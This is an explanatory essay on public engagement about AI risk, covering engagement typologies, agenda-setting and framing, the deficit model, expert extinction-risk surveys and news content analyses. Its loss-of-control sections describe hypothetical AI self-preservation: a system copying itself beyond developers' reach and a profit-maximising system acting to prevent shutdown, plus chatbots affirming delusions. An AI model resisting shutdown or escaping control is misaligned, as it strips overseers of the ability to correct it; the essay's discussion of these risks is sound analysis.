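# Public engagement on AI risk and how it informs the media and government

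## What public engagement on AI risk is and how it is meant to work

Public engagement on AI risk is any organised exchange with the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Examples include a scientist's newspaper article, a government questionnaire about a draft law, and a weekend on which forty randomly selected residents question experts and write recommendations. The organisers usually want people to understand the subject better. Many also hope that journalists will then ask better questions about AI and that governments will debate its risks with better information. That hope depends on assumptions about how the public, the press and officials influence one another, any of which could be wrong.

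### Informing, asking and deliberating

*A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) sorts engagement into three types by the direction in which information flows between the public and the "sponsor", meaning whoever commissions the exercise. In public communication, the sponsor informs the public and has no plan for handling replies beyond perhaps recording them. In public consultation, the public answers the sponsor's questions, but there is no formal dialogue. In public participation, information flows in both directions, usually in a group discussion that may change opinions on both sides.

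The distinction affects what anyone can conclude from the result. A consultation collects opinions that people already hold, while a citizens' panel collects the opinions that a group of ordinary people form as they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. There is no reason to expect the two to match. Rowe and Frewer listed more than a hundred techniques and argued that each of the three forms needs its own criteria of success. Their general test was whether full and relevant information gets from the right sources to the right recipients.

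That test suits a health authority that consults patients and then makes the decision itself. It is incomplete for AI risk, where the sponsor is often a campaign group or a scientist with no power to make law. Such a sponsor may inform the public well without affecting any decision, because the information has to go through newsrooms and parliamentary offices first.

### Three groups of risk

People who argue about "AI risk" often have different risks in mind. Most of the public debate concerns one of three groups.

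Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, deepfakes or harm to vulnerable users. For example, a chatbot might agree with a man in a fragile mental state who says that strangers are following him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review for governments by more than 100 independent experts, describes early research in which chatbots encouraged delusional thinking, but reports no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental illness.

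Misuse means deliberately using AI to hurt others. Governments worry most about a novice following a model's laboratory instructions to make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help such a person. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail.

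Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developers cannot reach and continue its task after they try to shut it down. The worst outcomes are existential risks: human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. Many of the people who fear these outcomes have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones.

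Official bodies categorise AI risks differently. The international report divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think for themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, has five areas: crime and misuse, the integrity of information, critical systems, slow social change, and catastrophic and existential risks. Its contributors hold that the first three have already caused considerable harm, and that nobody yet understands well what could trigger a catastrophe. Job losses are hard to place in any short list because some may have begun, while the mass unemployment people fear has not.

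The three-way division is useful here because communicators face a different task with each group of risks. A journalist can report a fraud by interviewing the victim. The evidence for loss of control consists of laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theoretical argument, and readers have to follow reasoning about systems that may not exist yet. Campaigners therefore disagree about which group to discuss first. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence public warning, opened with the risk of extinction.

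### Agenda-setting, salience and framing

Three ideas from communication research explain how talk in public is supposed to become action by governments.

Agenda-setting is the influence of media and other actors on which issues people and governments treat as important. Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016), in *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing*, define its usual form as the process by which more coverage of an issue leads people to see it as more important. Newspapers may therefore be very successful at getting readers to think about AI while doing little to change their opinions of it.

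*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) was the first empirical test of the idea. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate. They asked which problems the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the emphasis each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served those voters. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.967 for major news items. However, their tables name only five main issues, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few. Editors and voters may also have been reacting separately to the same events, especially the Vietnam War. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting, and that later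 work would have to match individuals with the news they used.

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. It differs from worry. Someone may answer "very concerned" when an interviewer brings up AI and never mention it when the interviewer asks what the country's main problems are. Politicians have limited time and care about that second answer, so a campaign that raises concern without raising salience may get nowhere. (Some scholars also use the word for how prominent a detail is within a single text, which is a separate matter.)

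Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, effects or remedies stand out more than others. Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that a frame can define the problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. He illustrates framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the programme with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when it was described as letting 400 die.

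Reporters can present the same AI story in different ways without getting a fact wrong. If a teenager comes to harm after months of conversation with a chatbot, one reporter may present the chatbot as a defective product, which points to age checks and lawsuits. Another may present the case as a sign that companies cannot reliably control what they build, which points to limits on building it. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field widened to cover such differences, from studying the prominence of issues to also studying the prominence of particular attributes of an issue.

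### The intended route, and where it can fail

Campaigners combine these ideas into an account of how the public can influence the law. Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a foundation that a small group set up in Amsterdam in 2021 to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Barten blames low awareness for the failure of safety rules such as SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, and asks, "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" The bill's history complicates this explanation, because California's legislature passed it in 2024 and it failed only when the governor vetoed it.

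An engagement exercise first has to change what people know and what they ask about. This can fail because the exercise reaches only people who were already interested. It can also fail with people who do pay attention, because the influence of media messages depends heavily on what the audience already believes (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007). According to Entman, readers may not notice even a heavily emphasised idea if it doesn't fit any idea they already have. A reader whose picture of dangerous AI comes from *The Terminator* may treat a careful article about loss of control as science fiction.

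Next, journalists have to cover the risk itself. They may ignore it, or write about a related subject that is easier to report, such as a quarrel between two chief executives. Political reporters have long done this. In the 1968 coverage that McCombs and Shaw analysed, campaign events and campaign analysis made up nearly half of the major items, and foreign policy made up a tenth. Even reporters who follow every rule of objectivity can adopt the framing of whichever source is best at handling the press, a weakness that Entman thought was common.

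Coverage then has to raise the salience of AI, which competes with prices, wars and hospitals for public attention. A month of headlines may leave people better informed and more worried about AI without making them rank it any higher against other issues.

Finally, officials have to respond. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that elected politicians follow public demand on issues that voters rank highly, but that insiders and institutions decide the outcome on other issues. They expect the technology lobby to win by default in the United States, where donors have set up Super PACs (political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) to help candidates who oppose AI regulation. Officials can also respond to a different risk from the one the public was hearing about, or hold a consultation and take no further action.

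It is also hard to say which version of public opinion officials should respond to. Entman imagines an issue that can be framed in three ways, which win 40, 50 and 60 percent approval. A government that adopts the most popular framing has not found the public's real opinion by doing so, since somebody chose the wording. On AI, where few people have settled views, a poll about "safety testing" and a poll about "slowing innovation" may describe the same bill.

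News coverage can also leave out possible remedies. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented two options, war soon or sanctions first, and hardly mentioned negotiation. As a result, negotiation gained few supporters, so politicians felt no pressure to discuss it. If news about AI presents the choice as one between faster development and voluntary company promises, a treaty or a licensing system may get little public discussion for the same reason.

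Trippenbach and colleagues cite campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights, and films such as *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, as evidence that the whole route can work. These precedents make the route plausible, but because they are all successes, we can learn little from them about how often a campaign raises salience and then achieves nothing.

The steps do not always come in this order. The Existential Risk Observatory goes to the press first and reaches the public through it. Other groups brief lawmakers directly, without involving the public. Officials also make news when they hold a hearing or publish a bill, and that news changes what the public thinks about. When attention, coverage and legislation all rise within a few months, as public attention did in autumn 2026, the timing alone does not show which of them caused the others to rise.

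### Who engages, and what they stand to gain

Researchers know the technical material, but for a long time many of them stayed out of public debate. AI100's *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, advises them to learn from climate scientists, who were also reluctant until they saw that outreach was essential. It favors conversation with the public over teaching it. Researchers also have a personal stake in public opinion. The report warns them against hype partly because public support for AI has gone through booms and busts. A scientist who warns of disaster may also gain an audience and research money.

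AI companies hold information about their systems that outsiders cannot check, and they keep much of it private. A good public reputation brings them customers and trust, and may bring lighter rules. AI100 reported the worry that some of what companies say about responsible AI is "ethics-washing", insincere ethical language that deflects scrutiny.

Campaign groups want a particular risk higher on the agenda. The founders of the Existential Risk Observatory said they expected wider awareness to bring more talent, funding and institutes to work on existential risk, give it higher priority, and make the people working on it more diverse. The group hoped to live on grants, so it had an interest in increasing funding. Its first target was a 25 percent rise in Dutch news articles that mention "existential risk", which measures coverage but not whether readers understood it. The founders also listed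 what others feared from such work, including panic, passivity and the topic becoming partisan. Trippenbach and colleagues, who come from campaigning and policy organisations, want to mobilise people to demand action, which does not necessarily make them well informed.

Public bodies such as ministries, parliaments and regulators engage the public to learn what people will accept and to make their own decisions more legitimate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) warns them against "participation washing", in which officials consult people for show after the decision has been made. The institute, a British research body, organises citizens' juries itself and so has a professional interest in the method, but the warning is sound because people who give up several weekends and hear nothing back learn not to take part again.

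An AI coalition is a group of organisations or people who speak or act together on AI while keeping their separate aims. Members reach more people, and a joint text carries more weight than a statement from any one of them, but they have to find wording that everyone can accept. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the World Internet Conference report alongside people from the University of Cambridge, the safety organisation SaferAI and a UNESCO office. The report includes a notice that it does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country. A journalist can therefore quote its list of risks as common ground, but cannot tell from it how seriously Huawei, for example, takes any one of them.

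### Which evidence can test which step

No single method covers the whole process of public engagement. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that surveys show how widespread a view is and how it changes over time, but they capture immediate reactions and explain them poorly. Deliberation gives people time and balanced evidence, but involves very few of them.

| Kind of evidence | Step it can test | What it leaves open |
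|---|---|---|
| Studies of news coverage | Whether journalists cover AI risk, and in which frames | What readers take from it |
| Opinion surveys | What people know, and how they rank AI against other issues | What caused any change |
| Experiments on messages | Whether a message changes knowledge or concern | Whether the effect lasts in ordinary life |
| Trials and briefings with lawmakers | Whether officials take up information | Whether public opinion played any part |
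| Citizens' panels and consultations | What people conclude or submit, and whether governments respond | What everyone else thinks |
| Records of coalitions | Whether coverage or official action followed a joint effort | What would have happened without it |

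## What an informed public conversation requires in theory

### From supplying facts to holding a dialogue

The deficit model is the view that the public worries or disagrees because it lacks facts, and that supplying facts is the remedy. Critics invented the label, and few people have ever used it to describe their own view. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, used it in a draft paper for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. In *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, Nerlich (2017) distinguishes two beliefs within the model. One is that communication means passing knowledge from experts to people who have none of their own to offer. The other is that people who know more about science will think better of science.

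Critics often trace the model to a 1985 Royal Society report on public understanding of science, known as the Bodmer report. Nerlich went back to the report and found no clear statement of the model there. The report called for people to understand the methods and limits of science as well as its facts. It said this would improve public decisions, "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made", but because people usually decide better when they understand the issue. But Nerlich also reprints a passage that notes that people who know more science give basic research more support, and treats this as a reason to explain more.

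*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 55 percent of the researchers who were asked blamed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" on misunderstandings of AI research. Yet the median researcher in the same survey gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction, so a member of the public who worries about such an outcome has not obviously misunderstood anything.

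The best-known case against the deficit model comes from sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills there. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area. Scientists assured farmers that the ban would last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. About 150 farms were still under restrictions when Wynne published *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which draws on long interviews with the farmers.

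The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically and keeps it out of plants. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and the grass takes it up again. The farmers knew other things that the scientists needed. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would reduce contamination, farmers warned that hill sheep, used to open ground, would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly gave up the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

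Wynne concluded that people judge information about a risk partly by their experience of the institutions that provide it. The scientists' misplaced certainty made the farmers less willing to believe them on a separate question, whether all of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The farmers suspected that some of it came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where the authorities had kept the effects of a 1957 reactor fire secret.

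Such cases gave rise to the dialogue model, the view that experts and officials must also learn from what the public knows and values. The Cumbrian example supports this view better for some AI risks than for others. Parents know how a chatbot has changed their child's evenings, and warehouse workers know how a scheduling algorithm affects their shifts. Nobody has comparable experience of losing control of an advanced AI system, so on that risk the public mostly contributes its values and its judgement of whom to trust.

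Facts still matter in the dialogue model. *Science in Society* (2004), a statistical re-examination of the deficit model, found that knowledge clearly helps determine attitudes to science, though less simply than the deficit model suggests. Nerlich worries that critics of the deficit model have pushed aside one of the useful jobs of science communication, giving people access to facts.

### Demystifying AI and involving more people

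The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions. Its *Mission AI* (2021) treats AI as a "system technology", a general technology that changes all of society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. The council derives five tasks from the history of those technologies. Two, demystification and engagement, concern public conversation. The others are making AI work in practical settings, regulating it, and settling the country's international position.

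Demystification means replacing extreme preconceptions with a realistic picture of what AI is and can do. WRR argues that inflated hopes lead to careless use and then disillusion, while exaggerated fears lead people to reject a technology and lose its benefits. The council recommends public registers of the algorithms that officials use, and education that helps people put news reports about AI into perspective, but it does not want the government to tell society "the truth" about AI. It also wants officials to choose their words carefully. Officials originally named a Dutch fraud detection system "Black Box", which may have encouraged the belief that nobody can understand AI.

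Engagement is about who takes part. Large companies and governments have the money and the motive to adopt a new technology early, and civil society usually arrives later, so the technology at first strengthens those who already have power. The council gives the example of the car. Cities rebuilt their streets for it and pushed non-drivers, who were mostly poorer, off the road. The council describes the current discussion of AI as a monologue by technical specialists. Trade unions, patients' groups and tenants' associations know how AI affects their members but often know little about the technology, so the council wants the government to fund training for them and consult them early.

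Demystification requires someone to decide which beliefs are myths, which is a serious weakness when the subject is AI risk. WRR's list of myths includes the ideas that AI could exceed all human capabilities and that it could turn against humanity. A government that had taught this in 2021 would have had to explain by 2026 why researchers at leading AI companies were publicly warning of the same thing. It is safer to teach people how to examine claims than to tell them which ones are true.

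### A checklist

These arguments imply that a listener needs six things to judge a claim about AI risk, whether or not they end up agreeing with it.

| Item | What the listener needs to know | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | What the speaker means by the main words | People read a verdict into names such as "Black Box" |
| A stated mechanism | How the harm would come about, step by step | A listener can question a step, but can only accept or reject a bare conclusion |
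| Evidence | What supports each step, and where it comes from | Observations of clay misled scientists about peat |
| Range of expert opinion | Who disagrees, and about what | A single spokesperson can hide a dispute |
| Uncertainty | How far wrong the estimate could be | Farmers could have planned for a longer ban |
| Possible responses | What people could do, and who would bear the cost | Those affected may know that a remedy will not work |

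### Applying it to "AI could cause human extinction"

Every important word in this claim needs explaining. "AI" may mean today's chatbots or systems that nobody has built yet. "Could" covers anything from a one-in-a-million chance to a likely event. Surveys usually group "extinction" with other existential risks, asking about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents put on literal extinction, though she says there is some evidence that the share is low.

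The usual mechanism starts with a mismatch of goals. Grace and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's words to say that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". The next step is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. For example, a company might tell a very capable system to maximise profit. The system can't earn anything once someone switches it off, so it acts to prevent that, and it may succeed if it plans better than its overseers. It doesn't need to hate anyone to do this. The argument needs at least one more step to reach the death of every human, and short versions tend to skip it.

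Sceptics can attack each step. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Catastrophe could also come by an entirely different route, such as a terrorist group using AI to engineer a virus. Someone who has heard only the conclusion cannot tell which route the speaker has in mind.

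Evidence is easier to get for some steps than for others. Researchers can test whether an existing system resists being switched off, but not whether a future one would defeat every human attempt to stop it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, informally called p(doom), into four components, and its authors know of no study that has asked experts to estimate them. Such a study would be more useful than another overall figure because it would show which components experts disagree about.

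#### What the expert estimates mean

The most familiar figures on AI risk come from 2023, when Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies. They asked 1,321 of the respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and a journalist can truthfully report either number. The mean is more than three times the median because some respondents gave very high answers, which raise the mean but not the median.

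The median is less stable than it looks. On this question, 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, so very few can have answered between 5 and 10 percent. Another 661 respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control AI. Of these, 51 percent answered 10 percent or more, and that difference of about four percentage points was enough to raise the median from 5 percent to 10. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, but different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be due to chance.

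Critics have objected to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract society from the discrimination and the threats to privacy and labour rights that AI already brings. Another objection is that researchers who fear AI are more likely to fill in such a survey. AI Impacts answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good reply to the concern about who responded, but it also means that many of the experts behind the figure had barely considered the question.

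Other forecasters give much lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while AI experts put it at 3 percent. The form of the question can matter more than the choice of expert. The same researchers showed one group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that the effect is general, because she knows of only one observation of it.

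Newer estimates come from different groups and answer different questions. Grace repeated her survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, including about 3 percentage points from AI. It also reports that company leaders such as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 percent. The audience at the Harvard event gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before it began, but they had chosen to attend an event about existential risk.

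In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10 percent. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Chivers quoted Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, who saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano described a different event and gave no probability, so nobody can tell whether the two researchers agree.

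Researchers' views may well have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35 percent told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, and neither measures a probability as the 5 percent figure does, but the change is a reason to give the year of that figure whenever anyone quotes it.

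#### Why experts disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what the estimates mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" as high as 99.9 percent, points out that many experts give no time frame and that the word may mean extinction, disempowerment or some other catastrophe. The rest comes from different assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard it is to make AI follow human intentions, and how well institutions will respond.

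Field found that the experts' answers clustered into two outlooks, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who leaned towards the tool view knew less of the safety literature. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (In the abstract, Field puts the share who had heard of it at just 21 percent, which does not match the paper's table.) Field concludes that communicators should begin by teaching the basic concepts. This applies the deficit model to experts instead of the public, and it has the model's usual problem. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the reading may not have caused the fear. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

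All these estimates express degrees of belief. A weather forecaster can check predictions against past rain, but there is no record of extinctions to check these estimates against. In 2023, 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Grace seems right to regard the figures as rough guesses, useful mainly because they refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

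The last item on the checklist is what to do about the risk. In 2023, 70 percent of surveyed AI researchers wanted society to give safety research higher priority. Governments could also require outside testing, license the largest projects, agree on a slowdown with other countries, or wait. People can't choose between these options from an estimate of the risk alone. Someone who puts the risk at only 1 percent may support expensive precautions because so many lives are at stake. A national pause may face opposition even from people who put the risk at 20 percent, because rival countries would carry on. These choices depend on values and on who bears the burdens, and AI researchers have no special authority over either.

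### Three proposed barriers

Even a complete explanation might fail to reach people. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three features of human psychology block messages about extinction. They take all three from research on other topics.

The first is avoidance of thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, people defend themselves against reminders of their own mortality by clinging to their existing worldview and minimising or rejecting the message. Trippenbach and colleagues infer from work on subjects such as cancer care and advertising that most people will dismiss a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". That inference is shaky because a person's own death is certain, whereas campaigners present extinction by AI as preventable, which may provoke a different reaction. Many people do accept the message at some level,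 and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll showing this. Still, admitting a danger to a pollster is easier than dwelling on it, so people could start to avoid the subject later.

The second barrier is poor intuition for exponential growth. If you put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square, the 64th square needs more than nine quintillion grains. People guess far too low in such problems, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapidly accelerating progress, feel unrealistic to readers. The evidence for the bias looks solid, and the bias could explain why people think the danger is far off, but not why they would reject Russell's argument about goals, which doesn't depend on exponential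 growth.

The third is the lack of personal reference points. Trippenbach and colleagues borrow the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves, and stretch it from memory to whether people accept a message and act on it. Nuclear war is an apparent counterexample, because it moved the public although few people had lived through a nuclear attack. They explain this by saying that in 1983 millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is plausible, but if a related experience is enough, experience with chatbots or computer failures might be enough for AI.

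Trippenbach and colleagues add some evidence from outside the laboratory. Three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement, and few people searched for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides that it linked to chatbots. This pattern fits their theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that parents could see what to demand from a chatbot company but nobody had told them what to demand about extinction. Their message test compared themes with one another and did not isolate any of the three mechanisms.

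All three barriers are in the listener's mind, but the case of Wynne's farmers suggests that the speaker matters too. Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the heads of companies that are still building it, and a listener may reasonably conclude that the warnings aren't sincere.

### Nuance and a message people can repeat

A full answer to the six items takes several pages, which is too long for people to repeat in conversation. The Royal Society's *Communicating AI* (2020), a note of a workshop for AI researchers, describes a smaller version of this problem, in which researchers need a clear message about an advance that also acknowledges the limits of any single paper. Its advice includes offering several credible scenarios, avoiding terms that mean different things to different people, and using a press release for the short version and a blog for the long one.

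Messages lose detail quickly as they spread. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) includes the Anthropic researcher's time frame of ten years. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits it, so a reader who sees only that headline cannot compare the estimate with any other. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk omits even more. It gives no mechanism, probability or specific remedy, which is probably why people who disagree about all three could sign it.

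A short message can leave things out without contradicting them. "Many AI researchers see a real chance that we lose control of AI for good, and they disagree about how large it is" is short enough to remember, and it prompts the listener to ask how that would happen. A speaker who begins with "AI will kill us all" will seem to be backing down when they add the uncertainty later. The scientists in Cumbria told farmers that the ban would last three weeks, a message every farmer could remember and repeat. When it turned out to be wrong, the farmers trusted them less on everything else.

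## What studies of news coverage and of journalists show

### How a content analysis works

Campaigners who hope to change news coverage of AI need to know what it already contains. Researchers find this out through content analysis. They collect a sample of articles, label ("code") the contents of each one against a fixed list, check the labels, and count them.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used this method to compare how news outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa covered AI risks. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 40 terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". The search returned 921,057 links, and 178,172 remained after they filtered out press-release services and aggregators.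 They could download only 31,252 of those because many pages had disappeared or required a subscription.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, did most of the coding. It picked out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society and wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect. It then sorted each summary into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. This produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles.

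To check the coding, the researchers categorised 300 of the summaries by hand. Compared with their categories, GPT-4o's had an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. F1 falls when a coder leaves out items that belong in a category or includes items that don't. GPT-4o's lowest score, 0.76, was for the category covering over-reliance on AI.

Even if every article is coded correctly, one that mentions extinction only in its last line counts as much as one entirely about extinction. Content analysis also cannot show what readers took from the articles, or whether they read past the headline. Finding that out requires experiments on readers.

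### Which risks lead in six countries

The table shows what percentage of each country's articles reported each kind of risk. It leaves out articles that reported no negative effect of AI, about three in five of those downloaded. One article can count in several rows.

| Risk category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
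| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
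| *Number of articles* | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

Allaham and colleagues report that socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes lost jobs and inequality, is the most common category in their pooled sample. But nearly two thirds of those articles are American, and misuse is the most common category in four of the six countries. The American result may also partly reflect the choice of outlets, since Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC supplied 30 percent of the American articles and business outlets naturally write about economic effects.

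Most of the articles in each of the smaller national samples come from one newspaper. The Jerusalem Post published 71 percent of the Israeli articles, and the Daily Maverick published 72 percent of the South African ones. The researchers suggest that South Africa's history may explain why its press pays attention to discrimination, but the interests of a few Daily Maverick reporters could also explain it.

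Loss of control has no row of its own. It falls under "AI safety, failures and limitations", which includes both AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones and software that works badly. A story about a chatbot that gets its facts wrong can therefore be counted in the same row as a story about human extinction, and the 20 percent figure for the United States doesn't show how many articles were about either.

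### How American outlets differ by political leaning

The researchers classified the American articles by the political leaning of their outlets, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2 percent from left-leaning outlets. Discrimination appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from the right and 24.9 percent from the left. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7 percent of articles from the right, compared with 36.7 percent from the left and 40.2 percent from the centre-right.

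Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets differed even more in what they wrote about each risk than in these numbers. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT disfavoured conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on police who arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition tool wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect. On misuse, right-leaning outlets feared that the government would make AI "woke", and left-leaning outlets feared that AI would spread far-right propaganda. Very few articles mentioned terrorists getting advice on biological weapons, the kind of misuse that most worries governments.

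On safety, left-leaning outlets also tended to describe unreliable systems or guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about dangerous capabilities, extinction and loss of control. The researchers illustrate this difference with quotations but do not count how often it appeared. The "right" group makes up only about 6 percent of the American articles and consists largely of opinion sites such as Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, because Forbes and Fortune are classed as centre-right. The finding is therefore better evidence about partisan websites than about what most conservatives read.

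### Existential risk in the news of 27 countries

A companion study by the same three researchers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), does give a figure for existential risk. It covers 16,312 articles on negative effects of AI, from 27 countries. It uses the same database, period and language model as the first study, so it is not independent confirmation of it.

This time the list of risks came partly from the articles. Two of the researchers separately coded 1,060 summaries, starting from a list based on government and company policies. They created new categories, including existential risk, for whatever didn't fit. Their agreement was 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

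GPT-4o did much worse with this longer list, with an F1 score of 0.60. The researchers therefore reported only the six of the twelve broad categories in which the model had found at least 70 percent of the relevant items. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Cognitive risks, including over-reliance and harm to mental health, appeared in 14.2 percent. Existential risks, which here include loss of control, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental risks in 1.9 percent.

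Existential risk accounts for less than 3 percent of all 42,853 articles the researchers downloaded. That figure is rough because the model wrongly added many items to some of the categories it was good at finding. The ranking also omits the six categories the researchers dropped, including the concentration of power.

Existential risk appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East, in 9.0 percent of articles, and less often in North America, in 6.7 percent. Worldwide, it appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent from left-leaning ones. The study also reports 23.1 percent for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but that group was tiny, and three articles out of 13 would give that figure.

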